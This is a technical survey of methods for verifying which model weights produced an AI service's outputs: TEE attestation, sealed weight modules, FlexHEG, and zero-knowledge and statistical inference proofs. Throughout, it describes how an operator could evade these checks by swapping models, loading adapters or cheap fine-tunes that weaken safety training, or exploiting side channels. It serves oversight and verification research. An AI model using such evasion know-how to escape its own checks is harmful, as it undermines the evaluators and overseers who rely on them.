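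Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard released in September 2026, applies this method to models that run on a customer's own computers. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing, created it. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements allowed to unlock them. Both the developer and the custodian, which runs the key service, sign it. The key service issues a single-use challenge and checks the evidence from the processor and, where the manifest requires it, the GPU. It also checks whether the relevant certificates have been revoked.

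The permission expires unless the program renews it. If a renewal fails, the program must stop serving the model and wipe the key. The key service would refuse a program with a different measurement, so a server could ignore this rule only if the approved program had a fault or somebody had broken the TEE. By contrast, a phone with altered software can ignore 3GPP's rule on deleting session data.

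*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports OPAQUE's claim that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration it describes instead runs the key service and the model's side of the exchange in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The demonstration's 91 tests check the logic of the standard but skip the cryptographic verification of GPU evidence.

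The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes one run of the demonstration, which loaded no weights and used no TEE. The key service released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and withheld it when Siddique changed the measurement. Siddique also points out that an approved measurement only identifies the software, so an approved program that can export the weights can still do so inside the TEE.

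Key release mainly protects the developer. In the case that opened this report, the developer is under suspicion, and a developer that holds the encryption key can encrypt the retrained model with it. The approved program would decrypt it as usual. An evaluator would still need a digest of the weights, either in the attestation report or in a manifest that the approved program checks against the weights it loads.

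### One signed record for weights, input and output

A digest in a report supports the weights claim. Two designs published in 2026 put the weights, the input and the output in one signed record to support the output claim as well.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, describe a system for testing AI agents under a regulator's supervision. The models run in a TEE, and for each reply the system can produce the record

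Sign('InfAtt', H(w, x, y), GPU_Att)

where w is the weights, x is the input, y is the output and GPU_Att is the GPU's evidence. The label InfAtt marks this as a record of an inference, which is one run of the model. The system computes the digest of the weights once and reuses it, so each new reply requires digests only of the input and output.

Trusted Model Environment, the design by Duddu and He, is for groups that want a model to answer questions about private data without showing the data to one another. It links three signed statements:

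σ_M = Sign(H(weights))

σ_in = Sign(H(input))

σ_inf = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, output))

Each signature also covers the verifier's challenge. The symbol π stands for the system prompt, which a digest of the weights does not cover. If the prompt is secret, its owner has to publish its digest in advance so that the verifier has something to compare against.

Suppose an evaluator publishes the digest of the model it tested, and a customer later receives a reply with such a record. The customer computes the digests of the question and the reply, checks the signature, and compares the weights digest with the published one. If everything matches, the customer has evidence for the output claim.

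However, the chip has not checked the model's arithmetic. The customer concludes that the reply came from the stated weights because the measured program is supposed to run the input through them and sign the result. A bug in the program or a successful attack on the TEE could produce a correctly signed record of a computation that never happened.

### Making a record for every reply

In both KNOX and Trusted Model Environment, the program makes a signing key inside the TEE at start-up, the hardware attests to that key once, and the program then uses it to sign the records. This avoids a hardware signature for every record. In KNOX, a hardware attestation took about 4 milliseconds, and a signature with the program's key took about 0.1 milliseconds.

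Like the session keys in AKA, this signing key spares the parties from repeating the full exchange. The SIM card hands its session keys to the phone, but the signing key stays in the TEE. Both arrangements are vulnerable to changes after the initial check. A record signed in the afternoon may rest on hardware evidence from that morning, so the verifier has to assume that nobody has broken into the TEE since then.

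Duddu and He can also cover several customers with one hardware attestation. With four customers, the program computes a digest of each one's question and answer, LA to LD. It combines LA with LB and LC with LD, then combines the results into a single digest for the hardware to sign. To check that LC is included, the third customer needs only LD and the combined digest of LA and LB, and learns nothing about the other customers' questions. Doubling the number of customers adds one digest to what each must receive.

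### Test results and limits

The two designs used similar hardware and fairly small models.

| | KNOX | Trusted Model Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel TDX processor, NVIDIA H100 | Intel TDX processor, NVIDIA H100 |
| Main models tested | 8 to 14 billion weights | 7 to 9 billion weights |
| One-time digest of the weights | not counted in the overhead | 58 to 65 seconds |
| Added time for evidence | less than 1% | 0.02% to 0.18% with hardware attestation |

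KNOX's figure includes checking and recording each action an agent takes, as well as signing the evidence. Trusted Model Environment's figure covers only the evidence. Its filters for sensitive information take much longer, but a verifier would not need them just to identify the weights.

Neither figure includes the overhead of running the model in a TEE. Both papers cite earlier benchmarks that put this below 7%. Schambach and colleagues measured a much higher overhead when they ran Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA H200. Throughput overhead was 62.8% at worst and fell to 35.0% as the server handled more requests at once. The tests used different set-ups, so neither result establishes the overhead for a much larger model. A company deciding whether to attest its whole service would care far more about this overhead than about the milliseconds spent on signatures.

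The tests also did not cover the largest models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of 2025 have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, at least ten times as many as any model in these experiments. Duddu and He chose models that would fit on one GPU together with their filters, and expect the method to extend to several GPUs.

Both designs' threat models exclude side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from indirect signs such as timing. KNOX's also excludes attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. This is a serious exclusion for an evaluator who suspects the operator, because the operator has that access. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that recent physical attacks such as TEE.fail have exposed secrets from TEEs, and say that KNOX's guarantees would apply once manufacturers have defended against them.

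### A commercial service: Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted, which runs its models inside TEEs. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that a proxy program on the customer's side checks the attestation evidence before sending any data, and refuses to connect if the evidence is invalid or doesn't match the approved values.

On AMD processors, the proxy sends a challenge and checks the processor's evidence itself, but uses an NVIDIA service to check the GPU's. On Intel processors, the Intel Trust Authority service examines the evidence and issues a signed token valid for a few minutes, so the proxy only has to check the token. Cohere also attaches an attestation certificate to every response.

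The attestation covers:

- whether the processor and GPU are genuine
- whether debugging is off and the GPU is in its confidential mode
- the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the "inference workload" and the container policy, which governs the packaged software
- the GPU's firmware and driver
- the public key that the proxy uses to encrypt requests

Including the public key ties the evidence to the machine that receives the customer's data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that this is necessary because a valid report about a machine does not by itself show that the customer is connected to it.

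Cohere publishes the approved measurements, and says that its code is open source and that outsiders can rebuild it to confirm them. The list has no separate entry for the weights. If they are part of the measured workload, replacing them would change its measurement, but if the workload loads them after being measured, the same evidence could accompany different models.

This matters less for the service's main purpose, keeping customers' data private from Cohere and whoever runs the computers. A customer can have good evidence of privacy without knowing exactly which weights produced an answer. But an evaluator checking for a swapped model would need the digest that KNOX and Trusted Model Environment add.

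### Counterparts in AKA

A mobile network sends a SIM card a token to prove its identity, but attestation has no equivalent. A server chip can answer a challenge from anyone, because a signed report on one challenge does not help anyone forge a report on another. A program about to receive a decryption key does need to verify that it is connected to the right key service, but it does this through an ordinary secure connection.

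| Part of AKA | Counterpart in attestation |
|---|---|
| K in the card | Secret keys in the processor and GPU |
| Home operator's copy of K | **None**; verifiers use public keys and certificates |
| Functions f1 to f5 | Digest, authentication-code and signature algorithms |
| RAND | The verifier's challenge |
| SQN, and AK to hide it | **None** |
| AMF | **None** |
| MAC, which authenticates the challenge | **None** |
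| RES | The signed report |
| XRES, computed in advance | **None**; the verifier checks a signature |
| CK and IK, which the card gives to the phone | Session and signing keys that stay in the TEE |
| Visited network relying on the home operator | Customer relying on a service such as Intel Trust Authority |
| **None** | Measurements of the software, and their expected values |
| **None** | Digest of the weights |

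## The case for a purpose-built sealed module

Attestation systems such as KNOX offer no guarantee against an operator with physical access to the machine. Some researchers therefore want to put the weights, or at least the equipment that checks them, in sealed hardware built for the purpose.

### Why not rely on general-purpose chips

According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and a failure in any one of them can expose the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) quotes a hardware specialist who said it is "very difficult" to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. The paper adds that leading AI chips have no region reserved for security functions. NVIDIA's GPUs handle these functions in a processor that has other duties.

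Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware itself after they sell the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 GPUs, about as many data-centre GPUs as NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. If the security functions were in a separate device, its designers could improve it without delaying or replacing the AI chip.

A small device's security is also easier to verify. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) describes a mathematical proof that a compact piece of security hardware, which relies on no trusted software, meets its security claims. According to the paper, a similar proof is infeasible for Intel's SGX, an older TEE, because it would have to cover too much of the processor, and any later change to the processor would invalidate it.

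### Sixteen bytes and 200 gigabytes

A SIM card can do all its secret work inside because the secret is tiny. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes. A model with 400 billion weights, such as Llama 4 Maverick, takes up far more, even at only 4 bits per weight:

400 × 10^9 weights × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 200 × 10^9 bytes, or 200 gigabytes

200 × 10^9 ÷ 16 = 12.5 × 10^9

The model is about 12.5 billion times the size of the key and needs much more computation. The card computes a few short codes and then waits for the next challenge, while a model reuses its weights for every piece of text it produces. Anthropic points out in its work with Pattern Labs that this arithmetic needs direct access to the values of the weights. A digest can't replace those values, so the weights have to be wherever the model runs.

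A manufacturer could fix a SIM-sized token beside an AI chip. The token would have room for a signing key and a 32-byte digest, and it could answer a challenge by signing "weights digest 2cf24dba…". But if the operator's software supplies the digest, the operator can send the digest of the evaluated model while the AI chip runs another one. Even if all 200 gigabytes of weights passed through the token on their way to the AI chip, the token's signature would show only which file passed through, not that the chip used those weights for a particular reply.

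Small sealed modules of this kind are already common in data centres. Microsoft builds a tamper-resistant one into every new Azure server to protect cryptographic keys. To protect a model in the same way while it runs, designers have to enclose the AI chip as well, or find a reliable way for a small device to check what the chip does.

### The secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module that would store the weights and do all the model's computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. A user's text would go in and the reply would come out through a narrow set of commands fixed in the hardware. No command would release the weights, just as no command makes a SIM card release its key, K.

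Unlike a TEE, the secure weight module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions, so an operator could not run a program that copies the weights. The hardware would divide the memory into a store that accepts weights only once and a separate area for inputs, intermediate results and replies. Fixed connections between the two would keep weights from leaking into the second area. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip carried out an invalid operation.

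Banks and cloud companies have used sealed modules to protect keys for many years, but those contain fairly simple circuits. The secure weight module needs something close to a full GPU inside the seal. *AI Security Priorities* describes the module as "several years away from production readiness". Leading firms estimate that developing resistance to tampering by a well-funded state would alone take 18 months to four years. *AI Security Priorities* recommends the module in addition to TEEs; the experts it consulted ranked TEEs fourth in importance and the module eighth.

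Even if the module keeps the weights sealed, someone can collect the model's replies and train another model to imitate it. The SIM card doesn't have this problem, because its responses reveal nothing useful about K. The module might limit this by returning less detail, adding noise or checking for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key module can safely offer, and *AI Security Priorities* finds no equivalent body of work for AI models.

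The module's main purpose is to prevent theft, which matters more to the developer than to an evaluator. The features useful to an evaluator are the signing key, the write-once store and the computing done inside the module. A digest computed as the weights entered the store would stay accurate, because nobody could replace them afterwards. The agenda calls for attestation mainly so that outsiders can check that a module is genuine before anyone loads weights into it. An evaluator would also need the module to sign the digest and, to support the output claim, each reply.

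### FlexHEG: a checking processor and an enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would keep the ordinary AI chip and add protection around it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two main parts. The first is a "guarantee processor" that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt data and sign statements, and its design would ideally be public. The second is a sealed enclosure around both chips and their memory. If sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secrets, including the signing key, and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

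This is like sealing the SIM card and the phone in one box and making the card handle everything the phone sends or receives.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes an "interlock", in which the guarantee processor controls the only route into the AI chip. The weights would have to take that route, so the processor could compute their digest without relying on the operator's software. It could also repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations to check them, so it would not have to rely on the chip's internal workings. An NVIDIA Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so checking the work of one of them would take roughly 1/192 of the chip's computing power.

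Petrie and colleagues call the signed statements "receipts". Each receipt records what data the chip processed and how, and can include digests of the data. For a chatbot's reply, the data would be the weights and the user's text. Receipts could show that a deployed model is the one that passed a certain evaluation, or that particular safeguards were in place when it answered.

Large models run on many chips, so the devices would combine their receipts. Suppose three devices contribute 40, 35 and 20 units of computation to one result. A guarantee processor could add these up and sign a statement that the total was below 100, which is all the verifier would learn.

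Receipts could also help to show what a data centre has not done. If they account for the full capacity of its chips, no capacity was left for undeclared work. This would catch an operator who attests one model and secretly runs another on the same machines, but not one who runs it on other chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

Petrie and colleagues describe these mechanisms as rough sketches. An existing prototype measures an AI chip's power use in detail, which falls far short of reading all its data. The project has also become less ambitious. David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, imagined a device that would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself, without reporting to any authority. He and his co-authors now consider key parts of that plan infeasible for early versions, partly because nobody could justify trusting a device that much without long experience of using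 it. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections.

### Certificates for everything a chip does

Baker and colleagues propose hardware-backed workload certificates that the AI chip and its host processor would produce without an added device. A certificate might confirm that a specific model produced a specific text from a specific input, much as KNOX's records do. But Baker and colleagues also want the certificates to be complete, so that an operator could not run another model without leaving a record.

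They attach demanding conditions:

1. The chips must run only approved system software, and any attempt to disable this restriction must leave evidence. Unless the chips are fully tamper-proof, inspectors must examine a random sample of them.
2. The operator must be unable to read or overwrite the signing key without leaving evidence.
3. The system software must check what the operator declares. The operator states whether a job is training or inference and where in memory the weights are, and the software compares this with the code and data. Otherwise, the operator could disguise one model's weights as ordinary data.
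4. Each chip must check that the others working with it run the same software, so that a chip without these controls cannot join the group unnoticed.
5. The operator must be unable to hide certificates. A chip could keep a protected count of those it has issued, or the verifier could compare the computing time they cover with the total available.

The protected count works like the SIM card's count of wrong PINs. The third condition is much harder to meet, and Baker and colleagues list it among the open research problems. They also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to meet the first two. Without a major effort, perhaps including replacing millions of chips, they expect on-chip methods to have flaws that an operator could exploit.

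A separate device, such as FlexHEG, can use simpler and more secure hardware, but it gets a less complete view of the AI chip. Recording all the traffic on a connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the device would have to process the data immediately or keep only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such records whether the chips ran only the declared program.

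### Cost, heat and repair

A sealed box around an AI chip has to let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the seal either between the chip and its cooling plate or around both. A seal between them would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the seal went around both, liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the box and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

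A sealed box is hard to repair because, for security, nobody should open it after the manufacturer closes it. The manufacturer could include spare chips, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. Spares would work better in NVIDIA's NVL72 system, which connects its chips through a hub, than in Google's grids of chips, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others. Putting each chip in its own box would reduce the loss from a failure, but each type of chip would need a more carefully fitted enclosure.

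Petrie and Aarne guess that AI companies would ordinarily tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2%, rising to 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong high-level support. The cost depends partly on what the module encloses. They estimate that encrypting all the traffic between an H100 and neighbouring GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. Keeping the memory inside the enclosure would avoid the 11% loss. *AI Security Priorities* suggests a target of less than 10% performance loss for the secure weight module. All these figures are for devices that don't yet exist in full.

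Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started when the study appeared in April 2025, the change would not be complete before about the end of 2028. A modified network card fitted to existing servers could arrive sooner but would be easier to separate from the AI chip.

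### Hardware for models that keep changing

Developers release new models every few months, and specialised hardware takes years to design. FlexHEG and the secure weight module could both accept new weights, so neither would need new hardware for every release. A change in how models work would be a more serious problem, because *AI Security Priorities* describes a chip designed for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and a different type might not run on it. FlexHEG is more adaptable because its owners or regulators could update the guarantee processor's software, and its interlock would work with different kinds of AI chip.

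The most rigid option is to build the weights permanently into the chip. Gloria Z (2026) calls such chips "theoretically possible" in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. A chip that could run only one approved model would make some violations physically impossible. But Gloria Z thinks it would be too restrictive for an industry whose models and workloads change so often, and would need a specially tailored manufacturing process.

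Such chips already exist. The Canadian company Taalas announced one, the HC1, in February 2026, and AMD announced in August that it would buy the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). The HC1 contains the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and can't run any other model. It produces about 17,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second for each user. To make a chip for another model, Taalas has to change only two of about 100 metal layers, which takes around two months, according to *AI baked into silicon*. That partly answers the objection about manufacturing. However, the first chip appeared about 19 months after its model, which dates from July 2024, according to Willison (2026) in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*.

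Size is still a problem. The HC1 has an area of 815 square millimetres and its card draws about 200 watts, according to *Hardwired*. At the same density, a model with 400 billion weights would need 50 such chips, drawing about 10 kilowatts. Taalas also stores the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, which makes them less precise than the weights Meta published. An evaluator would have to test the chip's version, because results for Meta's version might not apply to it.

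Fixed weights do not fully determine a model's behaviour either. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the HC1 accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model without replacing its main weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undermined a model's safety training. The developer in the evaluator's case might therefore make a hardwired model refuse less often by loading an adapter. To rule this out, the evidence would have to cover the adapter as well as the chip. A remote customer would also need proof that the reply came from the hardwired chip rather than from an ordinary GPU beside it.

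## The case for proofs that trust no hardware

With attestation and sealed modules, the verifier must trust a device in the operator's building. Some cryptographers would rather trust no device there. They argue that if the operator owns the machine, the verifier should check the computation instead, because correct arithmetic gives the same answer on any machine.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves the trust to the chip's maker. The verifier then relies on the maker's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels. Attestation also ties a service to certain GPUs and leaves out other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Song also objects to a receipt signed by the provider, calling it "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that anyone can check a cryptographic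 proof at any later time without having the weights.

The claim to be proved resembles the SIM card's response, RES = f2_K(RAND). Solberg writes it as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the reply, W the weights, x the prompt and r a random seed, which the model needs if it picks each word partly by chance. The home operator has its own copy of K, but a customer has no copy of W, so the provider has to prove that the equation holds without revealing W.

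### From commitment to proof

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation is correct and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs.

1. Before offering the service, the provider converts the model to whole-number arithmetic and publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. The customer sends the question, and the provider runs the model and replies "Ulaanbaatar".
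3. The provider runs the question and the reply through the whole-number model again and keeps every intermediate number. Cryptographers call this record the witness.
4. The provider commits to the witness and writes the computation as a set of equations that the witness must satisfy.
5. Random challenges determine how the provider must combine and answer for these equations. To spare the customer a long exchange of messages, the provider derives each challenge from a digest of everything it has committed to so far.
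6. The customer checks the finished proof against the commitment, the question and the reply.

A plain digest would also fix the weights, but a verifier would need the whole file to check anything about them. A commitment lets the provider prove later that particular values match it. Many systems build the commitment from a tree of digests, much as Duddu and He combine several customers' records into one.

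### Checking a sum without adding it up

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how a method called sumcheck lets a verifier check such a sum without seeing all its terms.

Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 1 and 7 and the inputs are 1, 1, 2 and 1. The products are 3, 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 17. The provider commits to the four products and claims that they total 17. Checking this claim involves arranging the products in two rows and extending each column in a straight line to rows beyond those two.

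| | y = 0 | y = 1 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| x = 1 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| x = 10 | −7 | 25 | 18 |

The provider sends the formula for the row totals, 8 + x. The customer checks that the two real rows give 8 + 9 = 17, then picks a random row, say 10, for which the formula gives 18. The provider justifies the 18 in the same way, by sending a formula for the entries along that row, −7 + 32y. The customer checks that the two real columns give −7 + 25 = 18, then picks a random column, say 4, for which the formula gives 121. The provider then uses its commitment to prove that the extended table has 121 at that point.

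A dishonest provider who claimed a total of 18 would need a different first formula, such as 8 + 2x, because 8 + 10 = 18. At row 10 this formula gives 28 instead of the true value of 18, so the provider has another false number to defend. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so the last false number will conflict with the commitment unless the customer happens to pick that point. Sable draws its challenges from about 2^124 possibilities.

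Four products take two rounds, and doubling the number of products adds only one round. A sum of a billion products takes about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the weights and inputs have separate commitments, so the formulas describe curves instead of straight lines.

The arithmetic also wraps around at a large prime number, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. Sable's prime is about 2.13 billion, so a sum wrong by exactly that amount would look right. Solberg prevents this with extra checks that keep the numbers too small to wrap.

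For steps in a model that are not sums, such as exponentials, the provider uses a fixed table of allowed input-output pairs, like 5 and 148 (e^5 is about 148.4), and proves that every such pair in its computation appears in the table.

The formulas in the example reveal a little about the hidden products. Zero-knowledge systems prevent this by masking the formulas with random numbers, but Sable does not do this yet. Solberg estimates that a system like Sable would leak a private model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. Sable therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

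### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the provider ran the committed model's computation correctly, but the model's answer can still be wrong. If the model answers "Almaty" when asked for the capital of Kazakhstan, the provider can prove that reply as easily as the correct one. The proof also doesn't show what else the provider is running, so a different model could be running on the next machine.

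Song points out that such a proof shows only that the provider has a record of a correct computation, not where or when it took place. A provider could draft the reply with a model that needs less compute, run the committed model over the draft, and prove the result if the committed model would have chosen the same words. The customer would be no worse off, and the provider would still have to do the full computation.

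In the case that opened this report, the evaluator would receive the commitment and some proofs during its test. If the developer later served a retrained model, it could prove the new model's replies against the old commitment only where both models gave the same reply. It would have to publish a new commitment, and anyone could see the change.

### FlashProve

Anthropic had publicly promised a prototype of provable inference, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. On 2 November 2026, the company released one called FlashProve, which it built with researchers at institutions including EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Constantin quotes the company as calling the work "intermediate progress".

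FlashProve tests its method on a version of Llama 4 Maverick that another party had compressed to 4 bits per weight. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights. The proving work grows mainly with the number of weights each token uses. The server keeps the weights in ordinary memory and moves them to the GPU one layer at a time, so one H100 with 80 gigabytes is enough.

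| FlashProve on one H100 with 24 processor cores | |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model, once | about 39 minutes |
| Requests that one commitment covers | about 16 million |
| Customer's download for each commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed, 24 requests at a time | 111 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |

These figures come from Pogorelec and from Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*; Solberg gives the same speed and proof size. The speed depends on handling many requests together. With a single request it drops to 17.4 tokens a second, so a proof for 1,024 tokens takes about a minute. A batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes, and every customer in it waits that long for a proof, though the provider can send the reply first.

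The limit of 16 million requests exists because the commitment hides the weights for only a certain number of uses. Solberg puts that number at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. After that, the provider has to commit again.

Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, on eight H100s. At the heaviest load tested, it takes about 94 times as much. Song specifies that the comparison measures prefill, in which a model reads existing text all at once. Writing new text is much slower per token. In a test that Solberg cites, a 32-billion-weight model took 0.46 seconds to read 4,096 tokens and about 0.6 seconds to write another 15. A comparison with the GPU time for a full reply would probably give a lower ratio.

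Anthropic's model Claude helped write FlashProve. Claude's choices may be hard for people to audit, so the team stated and proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow reference one in Lean, and they agreed on every test proof. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly, so somebody still has to read the Lean statements by hand. The program that makes the proofs has no such formal guarantees. A fault in it could not make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it might expose the weights.

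Proofs also depend on cryptography. FlashProve uses only hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers, according to Razzaq. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some widely used cryptography but did not name the algorithms.

### One token per proof

Under FlashProve's default settings, a proof checks a single token. According to Solberg, the proof takes a window of 1,024 tokens and shows which next token the committed model ranks highest. Everything earlier in the window counts as input, whoever wrote it. The speed of 111 tokens a second is therefore the rate at which the prover reads tokens. The prover checks 24 tokens, one for each window in a batch of 24, in about 221 seconds, or about one every nine seconds.

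An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but its test is looser than requiring each token to be the one the model ranks highest. A provider who wants evidence for a whole reply would need this setting or a separate proof for each token.

The context window also holds only about 750 English words, including the question, whereas many customers send whole documents. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that makes most commercial models' replies vary. If a provider cuts a reply short, it can still produce a valid proof for the shorter text.

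Sable has fewer of these limits. A single proof covers every token of a reply and the rule for when to stop. If the model samples, the proof also covers the use of a random seed that the provider cannot choose freely. Sable handles up to 16,384 tokens. In exchange, its proofs are not zero-knowledge and are much larger, at 106 to 477 mebibytes.

### The whole-number version of a model

FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic isn't exact enough. GPUs round after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A GPU may change the order when it handles a different number of requests at once. If two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference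 can change which one the model picks, which can then change every later word.

The whole-number version gives the same result every time, but that result sometimes differs from the original model's. FlashProve's highest-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, it differed at 13.7% of positions. These differences don't necessarily make the model much worse. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test.

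An evaluator therefore needs to know which version it is testing and which one the public gets. Solberg proposes serving the whole-number version to everyone. Song considers this unrealistic for a commercial service, and notes that an honest provider who serves the ordinary model would sometimes fail to produce a proof. Even the failure would leak information, because it depends on numbers inside the model that the proof is supposed to hide.

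### How far the cost has fallen

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights in its smallest version. It was still a normal test case for this kind of proof in 2025. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved one GPT-2 inference in less than 25 seconds, about 185 and 279 times faster than two systems from the year before.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token. The DeepProve system covers every token a model generates in response to a prompt. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3. Checking takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

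Systems that run on GPUs have gone much further in model size.

| System | Model | Reported proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 seconds for one inference | 16-core processor |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | server processor |
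| Attestable (August 2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | H100 GPU |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 111 tokens a second | H100 GPU |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 GPU |

Attestable is a start-up, and its figures are early results from handling one request at a time. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that its system accepts up to 16,000 tokens and, like FlashProve, relies on whole-number arithmetic.

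The systems prove different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. By Solberg's figures, FlashProve is about 50 times as fast as zkLLM per token and per weight in use, partly because it ran on a faster GPU. The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds.

The remaining overhead comes partly from the hardware. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs need exact whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The provider must also commit to every intermediate value. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable commits to about 600 billion values, nearly 20 times the number of weights in the model. Even so, Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. That might be acceptable for a legal document or a safety test, but it is expensive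 for casual conversation.

### Cheaper checks with statistical evidence

Some methods accept a small chance of error in exchange for less computation. TOPLOC, published in 2025, leaves the model unchanged and has the provider return a short fingerprint of the numbers computed inside it. A verifier with its own copy of the weights runs the same text through them and compares fingerprints.

Rounding makes the numbers vary slightly, so the verifier must accept a near match. An honest provider with a different GPU may fail if the tolerance is too narrow, and a slightly altered model may pass if it is too wide. The verifier also needs the full input and the random seed, and Song objects that a customer of a private model never has all of these. TOPLOC is better suited to services that run openly available models.

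In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues hide a test inside each request. The method has four steps.

1. The customer inserts three extra "sentinel" tokens at random places in the prompt. A setting keeps them from affecting the rest of the text.
2. The customer encrypts the prompt, and the provider runs the model on it with a technique that never reveals the text.
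3. The provider returns the model's scores for possible next tokens at every position.
4. The customer decrypts the scores and compares those for the sentinels with a list that a trusted party computed in advance.

The provider doesn't know where the sentinels are, so it can't use the genuine model only for them. A 100-token prompt has 176,851 possible sets of sentinel positions.

The scores are sensitive to changes in the weights. Across honest runs of the same model, the total difference was at most 10.9. It was at least 471 after a single training step on one piece of text, and at least 3,499 for an 8-bit copy. Pal and colleagues suggest a limit of 15 to 20. A developer who retrained a model to refuse less often would presumably fail this test by a wide margin.

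The method can miss a provider that skips some tokens. If the provider processed a random half of them, it would have about a one in eight chance, for each new token, of including all three sentinels and passing. If it left out just one token, it would usually pass but save almost no computation. The method also assumes that the weights are public and that the list of scores comes from an honest source.

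Its private computation takes more compute than any other part. A variant with added noise was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method for one pass through Llama-2-7B. That comparison dates from February 2026, nine months before FlashProve.

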